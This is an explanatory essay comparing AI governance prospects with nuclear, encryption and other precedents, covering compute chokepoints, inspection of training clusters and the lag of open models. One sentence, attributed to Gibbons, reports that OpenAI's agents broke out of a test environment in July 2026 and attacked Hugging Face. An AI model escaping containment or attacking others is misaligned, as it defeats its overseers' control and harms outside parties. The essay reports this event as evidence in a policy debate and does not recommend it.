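# Can advanced AI be governed? The optimistic and pessimistic verdicts and why they differ

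## What does it mean to call a technology governable?

AI governance consists of the laws, international agreements, company policies and technical controls that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Many proposals for it borrow from the governance of older technologies. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, mentions several such proposals from 2023. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The signatories of a Mozilla statement wanted openness and broad access, and others called for a moratorium on some research.

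All of these people assume that rules could make a difference. Analysts disagree about that, though both camps cite the same history. Optimists think governments can control advanced AI much as they have controlled nuclear technology, because advanced AI requires scarce chips and only a few large developers can build it. Pessimists think AI will escape control as software and cryptography did, because anyone can copy it, it is commercially valuable, and outsiders find it hard to inspect.

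In this debate, a technology's governability is the likelihood that rules can change what its makers and users do, given a stated aim, set of actors and period. *Governance Mechanisms as Promoters of Governability*, by Sjöblom and Andersson, traces the term's use in political science to the 1970s, when some writers argued that modern democracies had taken on too many tasks to remain governable. A later model, in *Exploring the concept of Governability* (2008), has three components: the system to be governed, the system that governs it, and the interactions between them. On that view, how governable a fishery is depends largely on who is trying to govern it and how. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) reaches a similar position for AI inside a single organisation. It defines governability as the degree to which people can know, interpret, act on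 and correct a system in use, and holds that this degree changes with the boundary they draw around the system.

### Aim, actors and period

A verdict on governability is therefore incomplete until its author says what the rules should achieve, whom they should bind and for how long.

Nuclear weapons show why the aim matters. Dozens of states could build or acquire them and only ten have done so, one of which, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. No state has used one in war since 1945. Vermeer counts both facts as unequivocal successes. Yet efforts to get rid of the stockpiles have had mixed results at best, and the established nuclear powers go on modernising theirs. The same technology has proved fairly governable if the aim is to keep the number of owners small, and much less so if the aim is abolition. (The long record of non-use is weaker evidence for the power of rules than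 it looks. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that fear of enemy reprisal, more than international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war.)

For AI, the aims that people propose run roughly from easy to hard:

1. Reporting: developers tell a government or the public what they are building, how they tested it and what went wrong.
2. Safety rules: developers may build what they like, but they must test and secure it to a set standard.
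3. Limits on use: the technology stays available, while certain applications, such as some weapons, are off limits.
4. Limits on who may have the technology: only approved states, firms or people may hold it, as with nuclear non-proliferation.
5. A halt to development: nobody builds systems beyond a certain point, for a time or for good.

Each step down the list requires people to give up more, and fewer defectors can spoil the result. A firm that ignores a halt may undo it for everyone, while one that files no report leaves a gap in the record. The order is only a rule of thumb. In Scharre and Lamberth's history of arms control, a complete ban such as "no gas" sometimes worked better than a partial limit because every state could see what was forbidden. Early twentieth-century limits on how submarines could fight collapsed once navies found them impractical in war. Halts have occasionally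 held too. In the 1970s leading biologists paused certain experiments that spliced together DNA from different organisms, and university and industry laboratories complied. That pause was narrow and temporary, and the researchers largely agreed on the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Developers ignored it, and Vermeer notes that many of its signatories did too.

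Changing the actors or period considered can reverse a verdict, just as changing the aim can. American export controls on encryption very likely slowed its spread abroad, but motivated users got hold of it anyway, and within a few years of 1996 the government had largely abandoned the controls. Someone judging them in 1985 and again in 2000 would have reached different verdicts, both correct. Timing also matters for a more general reason, which David Collingridge set out in 1980 and which is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, its makers can easily change the design but nobody can see the harms clearly, and by the time the harms are clear, the design has become hard to change.

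### Training, copying and use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, from writing text and computer code to producing images. Such a model is a network of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the model weights together hold what the model has learned.

Training sets those numbers. The developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Engineers call this computing work "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each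 a single step of arithmetic.

Once training ends, the developer has a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Running a trained model, as happens each time somebody asks a chatbot a question, is called inference. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release an open-weight model, which anyone may download.

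A regulator could try to control how advanced AI is trained, copied or used day to day, but controlling one of these does not guarantee control of the others.

AI is easiest to control physically during training. Regulators use compute as a proxy for capability because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it, compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" in ways that a model's abilities and training data are not. An authority can find large concentrations of chips, deny someone access to them and measure how much work they do. The same paper warns that existing policies assume such controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

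Copying a model file, by contrast, takes no special factory. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. After release, it can no longer decide who gets the model, monitor how they use it or withdraw a faulty version. This admission is telling because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself. Keeping the weights private does not fully contain a model's capabilities either, because developers can pass them on by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique called distillation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, so a limit on who may have a given level of capability might not last long.

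How well everyday use can be governed depends largely on where the model runs. A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can refuse requests and look for patterns of abuse. These controls don't apply to someone who runs downloaded weights at home or in a private data centre, and that person can also train the model further to remove its safety features. Hardware still limits use, though less than it limits training. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take substantial compute and expertise to run and modify, and they conclude that the danger of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. A ban on chip exports may therefore slow a rival's next training run and make large models more expensive to run, but it would not recall weights that are already on the internet.

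### Six conditions

Writers who compare past technologies tend to look for the same handful of circumstances that favour control. Six of them recur throughout the argument over AI:

- Physical chokepoint: there is a scarce material input, made by few suppliers, without which nobody can build the technology.
- Few capable actors: only a small number of states or firms can build it, so only a small number have to agree.
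- Verifiability: outsiders can check whether a party keeps a rule.
- Low forgone benefit: an actor gives up little by accepting a restriction, after counting the available substitutes.
- Shared perception of danger: the parties whose consent matters fear the same harm.
- Separability: people can easily tell harmful uses from harmless ones (some authors call this distinguishability).

The list combines overlapping lists in the literature, none of which has exactly these six entries. Several of the entries come from Scharre and Lamberth, who divide the prospects of arms control into desirability, meaning a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, and feasibility, which covers clear lines, the ability to comply, the ability to verify and the number of countries needed. They build on Sean Watts's six criteria and Rebecca Crootof's eight. Watts and Crootof both treat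 a weapon's effectiveness, which corresponds to forgone benefit in this list, as arguably the biggest obstacle to restraint. The physical chokepoint and the shared perception of danger feature more strongly in Vermeer's work. This list omits some entries from the earlier ones, such as Watts's question of whether army doctors can treat the wounds, because they concern weapons and apply poorly to software.

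### Four precedents and two readings

In an August 2024 study, Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The table gives his ratings and summarizes how he thinks each case turned out. "Dual use" means that a technology has both civilian and military applications.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
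|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of the 1970s) |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Slow spread, arsenals remain | Success under private leadership, with trade-offs | Early success, then collapse | 1970s pause held; gene-edited babies in 2018 |

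He draws three themes from the cases. Governance decays once the people involved no longer share norms about the technology. Physical things are far easier to govern than knowledge or code, so secrecy rules may be necessary but are seldom enough. Governments also need working partnerships with the private sector, which they had with the early Internet but lost over encryption.

The Internet column shows that physical infrastructure makes control possible, but someone still has to want that control. The American government could have used cables and machines to control the Internet, but it mostly chose to leave the system's design to others.

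Vermeer writes that AI "is like all these examples, and none of them", and that the right model depends on how the technology develops. If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes great resources to build and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, something like the nuclear system may suit it. If the risks are minimal, the Internet is the better guide. If AI becomes both accessible and dangerous, he would look to genetic engineering, and he urges caution about repeating what governments did with encryption. This advice is sensible, but four cases can only illustrate it, and he chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI.

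People who favour the nuclear reading think that AI already fits the first of those descriptions, or can be kept that way. They compare advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, because both are hard to make and possible to track. AI and nuclear technology also both have military and peaceful uses and demand rare expertise, and some people regard both as threats to human survival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, describes early proposals for nations to surrender nuclear technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous activities. The proposals failed, but some historians conclude from them that a transformative technology can briefly make such plans politically viable. The controls that states did adopt concentrated on things that inspectors could find: materials, tests and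 delivery systems. Vermeer accepts that the analogy is much less useful if AI has nothing comparable.

The software reading starts from the fact that a trained model is a file, like an encryption program, and not a physical object like a warhead. Vermeer tells policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sees merit in both readings. He likens AI to nuclear technology because its risks are irreversible and worldwide, but observes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once the weights are out. He suspects that treaties may be too slow to keep up. The comparison with encryption is weakest on hardware, because encryption software ran on ordinary computers and the largest AI models do not. Vermeer's own doubts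 about physical controls apply to a future in which people can easily build dangerous models on general-purpose machines. Bengio and colleagues report some movement in that direction, as distillation and methods for spreading training across many sites have already made many AI projects less dependent on large, centralised computing facilities.

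## Why do some judge frontier AI controllable like nuclear technology?

The optimistic argument concentrates on training and has five premises:

1. Nobody can train a frontier model without a very large number of specialised chips.
2. Only a few firms can make those chips, or the machines that produce them.
3. The clusters that hold the chips are so big, and draw so much power, that outsiders can find them.
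4. Few developers can afford such a cluster.
5. The most capable models endanger rival governments alike, which gives those governments a reason to agree on limits.

If all of this is true, a small group of governments could decide who trains the most powerful models and check whether anyone was cheating. Optimists are therefore claiming that four of the six conditions hold: a physical chokepoint, few capable actors, verifiability and a shared perception of danger. They say much less about the other two, low forgone benefit and separability, which critics of the nuclear comparison discuss at length.

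Proposals built on these premises differ widely. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, are among the most cautious. They regard compute as the easiest AI input to regulate, but they describe many of their own mechanisms as sketches and think controls may influence when a capability spreads rather than whether it does. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, addresses the narrower question of whether states could verify a treaty on AI training if they wanted one. He concludes that they could, provided they prepare for it.

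Others want new institutions. Altman's call for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation that inspects nuclear sites, has support from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who held up the same agency as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that would not use it for weapons. In O'Keefe's version, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes it, member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and together withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would let only states with adequate domestic regulation own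 powerful chips. (His plan appears in a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the trouble with the nuclear analogy, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian.)

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose the most ambitious plan, a "Compute Pause Button", in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want a world register of advanced chips, identity checks on buyers, production quotas and hardware that blocks any training run above a set number of FLOP. They compare this to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors check the accounts afterwards. They concede that some of the hardware isn't ready and that the political will may not exist. These proposals range from better information for regulators to a complete halt, which may need much stronger evidence.

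### Chips, suppliers and money

The argument that frontier AI depends on chips is that developers have improved their models by using more computing power, or compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers kept up the pace largely by spending more and building larger clusters. They had good reason to, because researchers have found "scaling laws", regular statistical relationships in which a model's average error falls as its size, training data and compute increase. These laws are less reliable for predicting particular abilities, which can appear suddenly.

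Running a popular model for its users also takes thousands of chips. But a given dangerous ability may not always require a huge cluster. Sastry and colleagues themselves expect better hardware and software to weaken controls over time.

Chips are also easier to withhold than data or algorithms, because two people can use the same algorithm at once but not the same processing power.

Few companies supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them. TSMC relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells those. The chip trade is more concentrated than the nuclear trade in this respect, since some steps in making advanced chips have only one supplier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, oversees trade in goods with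 both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses, and Sastry and colleagues report that each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities, but they agree that both depend on finite physical inputs. They write that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and that this lets the two countries decide what controls to place on advanced AI.

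Critics of the nuclear comparison disagree with its supporters about how many actors there are. They describe AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries, and point out that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments only two. Those figures show that private companies lead the field, unlike in the nuclear case. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because a model can be notable without being among the most capable. The frontier seems to have fewer actors. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the market for rented computing when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and most major developers of large models either belonged to one of the three or had a partnership that gave them access to its chips.

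### What an inspector could see

A worked example shows why optimists think a big training run would be hard to hide. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the level at which a 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, required American companies to notify the government. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, around 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

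- Dividing the size of the run by the speed of one chip gives 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run needs about 14.5 million chip-days.
- To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 145,000 chips.
- An Nvidia system with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The whole cluster therefore draws about 185 megawatts, and roughly 200 once networking, storage and cooling come on top.

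That is enough electricity for well over a hundred thousand American homes. For comparison, Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had recently announced, which would need a little over 25 megawatts for the chips and their servers. They also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Developers have since built much larger clusters, so the list is longer, but an inspector looking for a 200-megawatt site would still start with places whose locations are publicly known.

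From outside, the inspector could see long industrial buildings, cooling equipment and heavy power lines, and could also check planning permits and the grid operator's records. Satellite pictures would not show whether the chips were training a frontier model, answering search queries or running ordinary business software. To find that out, the inspector would need the owner's records or a trustworthy monitoring device on the chips. A government determined to cheat might also put the machines underground or inside another kind of factory, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground.

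A cheating developer could also split the training run across ten sites. Each would have 14,500 chips, draw about 20 megawatts and attract much less attention, but the developer would have to make training work across such distances. Or it could use fewer chips and take longer. The same run would take about 290 days with 50,000 secret chips and about four years with 10,000. Arms-control specialists make a similar calculation for uranium, called "breakout time", which is the shortest period in which a state could enrich enough for one weapon. They design inspections to catch a violation before that time runs out.

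### From uranium to chips

Controls on fissile material require each state that has renounced nuclear weapons to declare how much nuclear material it has and where. IAEA inspectors then check these declarations. They start with the stock at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. Any difference counts as "material unaccounted for".

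Small differences are normal in a plant that handles tonnes of powder and liquid, so the IAEA needs a threshold for which ones matter. It uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which that isotope makes up at least a fifth of the uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within about a year if it needs further enrichment.

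Inspectors also visit the declared sites, where they measure samples, compare the layout with the plans and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. For secret sites, Baker explains, the IAEA relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services, and it investigates far more often in states that have signed an Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes such inspections politically easier to start.

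Each step has a counterpart for chips, but none of them fits exactly.

| Nuclear control | Counterpart for chips | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| States declare their nuclear material and sites | States declare their AI chips and data centres | The same data centres handle private and secret work |
| Inspectors track kilograms and enrichment | Inspectors track serial numbers and chip speed | A chip count gives capacity, not which model the chips trained |
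| A significant quantity marks the amount that matters | A FLOP threshold marks the training run that matters | The material needed for a bomb changes little, while better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability |
| Inspectors take measurements and use seals and cameras | Inspectors check the chips and any monitoring devices built into them | Uranium's radiation reveals its composition; chips give off none, and secure monitoring devices need more research |
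| Inspectors and spies look for secret plants | Inspectors and spies look for secret data centres | Chips are harder than nuclear material to detect at a border |

The comparison is also imperfect because people can copy a trained model but not enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues admit that a chip, though often likened to uranium, is closer to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches it, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The trained model then corresponds to the enriched uranium. Stolen model weights are much more useful than even a stolen bomb design, because they let the thief skip the expensive training run, whereas someone with a bomb design still has to find fissile material. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments need strong computer security and should put controls in place before dangerous weights become widely available.

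Baker's case for optimism withstands most of these problems because he limits it to industrial-scale training on specialised chips. He compares each of three obstacles to inspection with what states accepted for nuclear technology. The first is secrecy, since companies and armies will not want foreigners near their computers. However, nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. The second is cost. By his rough estimate, directly inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The third is a lack of precedent, so he advises governments to begin with a limited system that they can extend later. The superpowers did this when they allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

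His conclusion depends on two things that do not exist yet: a way to check what chips have done without exposing the data on them, and a first inspection system, even an incomplete one. He acknowledges that states currently treat AI security as a fairly low priority and will probably tolerate less intrusion for it.

The nuclear track record he relies on is good but limited. The strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures and detected every known serious violation, but there were only a few, and a successful cheat would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did fail. IAEA inspections originally concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting.

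### How the nuclear system came about

Governments took decades to build the system that optimists admire, and their boldest plan, an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, failed at the start. American officials and scientists set it out in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in early 1946. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Sophia Hatz, cites two explanations. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues think Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add growing Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and manoeuvring in American domestic politics.

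Less ambitious arrangements followed. States founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. The treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, while the other members agreed not to acquire any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspections expanded in stages from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and governments strengthened them considerably after the failure in Iraq.

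Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963.

### Does the record deserve its reputation?

The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval carried argues that people who want to copy this system give it too much credit. It examines why countries that might have acquired the bomb did or did not do so. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, including a threat to end military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland found a bomb too expensive, while Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and all got it. Even China and France, which the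 treaty recognised as nuclear powers, joined only in 1992.

They are also unimpressed by the absence of nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there, and a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In their view, the world survived partly through luck, so its survival is a poor guide to policy.

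This objection is serious because it challenges the evidence for the optimists' central example. If American threats and high costs are the main reasons so few states have nuclear weapons, the treaty and the inspectors explain less than a simple count of nuclear states suggests. But the two explanations overlap. A great power can learn from inspections which states to threaten, and it can cite a treaty as a public reason for doing so.

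Sastry and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They mention North Korea and the political battles behind the treaty, and say only that the controls "likely deserve some credit" for slow proliferation and the absence of any nuclear terrorism. They call the system a proof of concept for governing a dual-use technology that many people want. The *Foreign Affairs* essay does not refute most of this modest claim. Optimists could also argue that the role of coercion helps their case. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to pressure because they depended on the United States, and a country that buys all its advanced chips abroad is open to similar pressure.

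The argument offers much less reassurance about the countries that lead in AI. The NPT mainly restrained states that did not yet have the bomb. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues believe the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. The United States and China might reach a similar understanding about third countries' access to chips. Limiting their own most advanced models would take a different kind of agreement, closer to the treaties in which the superpowers capped their own arsenals. Boudreaux and colleagues see little prospect of a multilateral deal until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

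### Where the technologies differ

Other critics accept that the nuclear system worked fairly well but doubt that it would work for AI. Klyman and Piliero put most weight on how easily peaceful uses can be separated from dangerous ones. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those two activities. They find no such clear separation in AI, where a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They expect chip controls to limit who can build the most advanced models but to do almost nothing about misuse once a model has spread, and they would put more effort into agreements about behaviour. One of their examples is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for how American and Soviet warships operated near each other but did not restrict the ships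 themselves.

Countries also have more to lose by giving up frontier AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear electricity and loses little commercially, whereas giving up frontier AI may set it back in medicine, software and much of the rest of its economy, as well as in defence. Companies and governments therefore have a strong incentive to get around the rules, and Klyman and Piliero cite Nvidia's repeated success in designing around American chip export controls.

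*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an essay in War on the Rocks, compares the people in charge of nuclear weapons with those in charge of AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which alarms many Americans, but voters choose presidents and Congress can remove them. The heads of AI companies decide when to release powerful models, and they answer mainly to investors. Gibbons also compares the two technologies on what the American military calls "surety", the assurance that weapons are safe, secure and under control at all times. Armies let almost nobody touch nuclear weapons, while AI companies make their money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Gibbons adds that companies do not always control even the models they are still testing, citing OpenAI's AI agents, which broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company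 Hugging Face.

These differences are a problem for anyone who wants to copy the whole nuclear system, but Hatz's review suggests that few researchers want to. She examined 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even without a close resemblance.

Nuclear history gives people terms for discussing AI governance. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which powers deter one another from bidding for dominance because any of them could sabotage the data centres involved. Nuclear history also provides a warning. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and he concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time to do it later. The Baruch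 Plan failed, but it makes an international monopoly on compute easier to propose.

Hatz's sample cannot settle whether AI is controllable, because she included only works that already drew on the nuclear domain for advice about AI. One group of studies in it draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations to propose rules that need neither a treaty nor a chokepoint. AI developers would have to show that risks stay below fixed limits, report accidents and near misses, and be liable for the worst outcomes. A government could apply these rules to companies on its own territory without knowing how many chips its rivals own. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that this kind of domestic governance is the harder and more urgent task, and that it should come before international frameworks.

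## Why do others judge AI uncontrollable like software and cryptography?

People who expect AI to escape control think mostly about what happens after training, when a model is a file and its developers may have published their methods. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone can copy a model's weights, or reuse a published method, at almost no cost.
2. Private companies lead the field, and they make money by spreading the technology.
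3. AI has too many valuable uses for firms or countries to give it up.
4. Harmful uses look much like harmless ones.
5. Outsiders cannot check whether developers and users are keeping the rules.
6. The computing work needed for any given ability keeps falling.

They conclude that rules can delay the spread of an ability but cannot prevent it. Of the six conditions, they think AI does not meet low forgone benefit, separability or verifiability. They also expect falling costs to gradually weaken the physical chokepoint and increase the number of capable actors.

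These claims are not equally strong. Nobody disputes that people can copy a file. The claim that outsiders cannot check compliance is far more plausible for someone running a downloaded model at home than for a developer training on 145,000 chips. The argument therefore depends heavily on falling costs, which determine how long dangerous models will need training runs of that size.

### The fight over encryption

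Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Until the 1970s, few people outside armies and intelligence agencies worked on encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. A year later the American government adopted an encryption standard with a 56-bit key, based on work at IBM, for its own unclassified data.

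The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on cryptographic research. The committee that studied the question proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). Because the government could not control the ideas, it concentrated on cryptographic products.

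Officials classed encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a separate licence for each foreign customer, and getting one could take months. Officials did not have to consider whether the customer could buy something similar elsewhere. They generally approved commercial products with keys of up to 40 bits and refused most others. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster approval for 40-bit products. A personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possibilities, so the same machine would have needed more than 5,000 years.

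The limit on key length was meant to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. Diffie and Landau explain that it didn't work because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough to protect a top-secret message. Rules that use FLOP as a sign of danger have a similar weakness, because FLOP measures how much computation went into training a model, not what people will do with it.

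In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. People uploaded it only to American sites, but foreign users soon had copies. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not try to stop the book. But the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a book of cryptographic code but not a floppy disk containing the same code (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History*, 2015).

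In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong 80-bit encryption. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that police and intelligence agencies could listen in. Companies, cryptographers and civil-liberties groups objected. In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users block the government's access. The administration then suggested that approved private firms hold the keys, and offered looser export rules to companies that agreed. By 1997 this plan had little support at home or abroad.

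Opponents also went to court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without asking for a licence. He argued that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, but a judge had dismissed a similar claim from Karn in 1996. Courts generally decided these cases based on whether they saw code as a way of expressing ideas or as a working tool.

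By then the government was already retreating, in steps that the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) sets out:

- Late 1996: President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which regulates exports with both civilian and military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way to recover the keys within two years.
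- 1998: The administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products.
- January 2000: New rules let companies export products of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.

Commercial pressure was a major reason the controls on cryptography were loosened. Banks, shops and hospitals had begun to need secure connections, and by the late 1990s a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

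### What the controls stopped and what they slowed

The controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined users abroad. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and judged the products to be as good, on average, as American ones. The plan to guarantee government access also failed, because hardly anyone adopted Clipper.

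The export controls did much better at delaying strong encryption in ordinary products. Diffie and Landau, who opposed them, call them "remarkably effective in diminishing the use of cryptography", even inside the United States, where using it was legal. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Security had to be built into a product from the start, and making a second, stronger version for Americans would cost more and show foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone. In *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996), Michael Froomkin also thought export controls were probably slowing the spread of cryptography in the United States.

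Nobody can say exactly how many years the controls delayed the adoption of encryption, because it was also hard to integrate into communication systems, and customers saw little benefit until many others had it. But the controls lasted for more than two decades after the invention of public-key cryptography, and some of their effects lasted longer. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on the weak keys that companies had once built for export. Kehl and colleagues trace that flaw directly to the old rules.

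Pessimists can accept this partial success and still doubt that it would help with AI. The NSA benefited from every year that most messages stayed readable, even if a few careful people used PGP. A government worried about terrorists misusing a downloaded model gains much less from a rule that mainly slows ordinary customers. Delay is more useful to a government that wants to hold back a rival country's whole industry.

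In 2026 the American government applied export controls to AI models. *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, published by ISACA, an association of information-security professionals, compares these controls to the earlier ones on encryption. It also cautions that the government had not published its directive and that some key facts were in dispute.

### How quickly open models follow

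A closed model will not spread the way PGP did unless someone steals or leaks the weights. But another developer can build an equally capable model and give it away. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that this takes about four months.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The lag for each day was the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The leading closed models were 8 points ahead on average (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate of the lag, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three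 months.

The four-month figure is a low estimate of how far open models lag. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score on the full results. They also warn that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers tune them for public ones, and that developers of closed models do not always release their best models.

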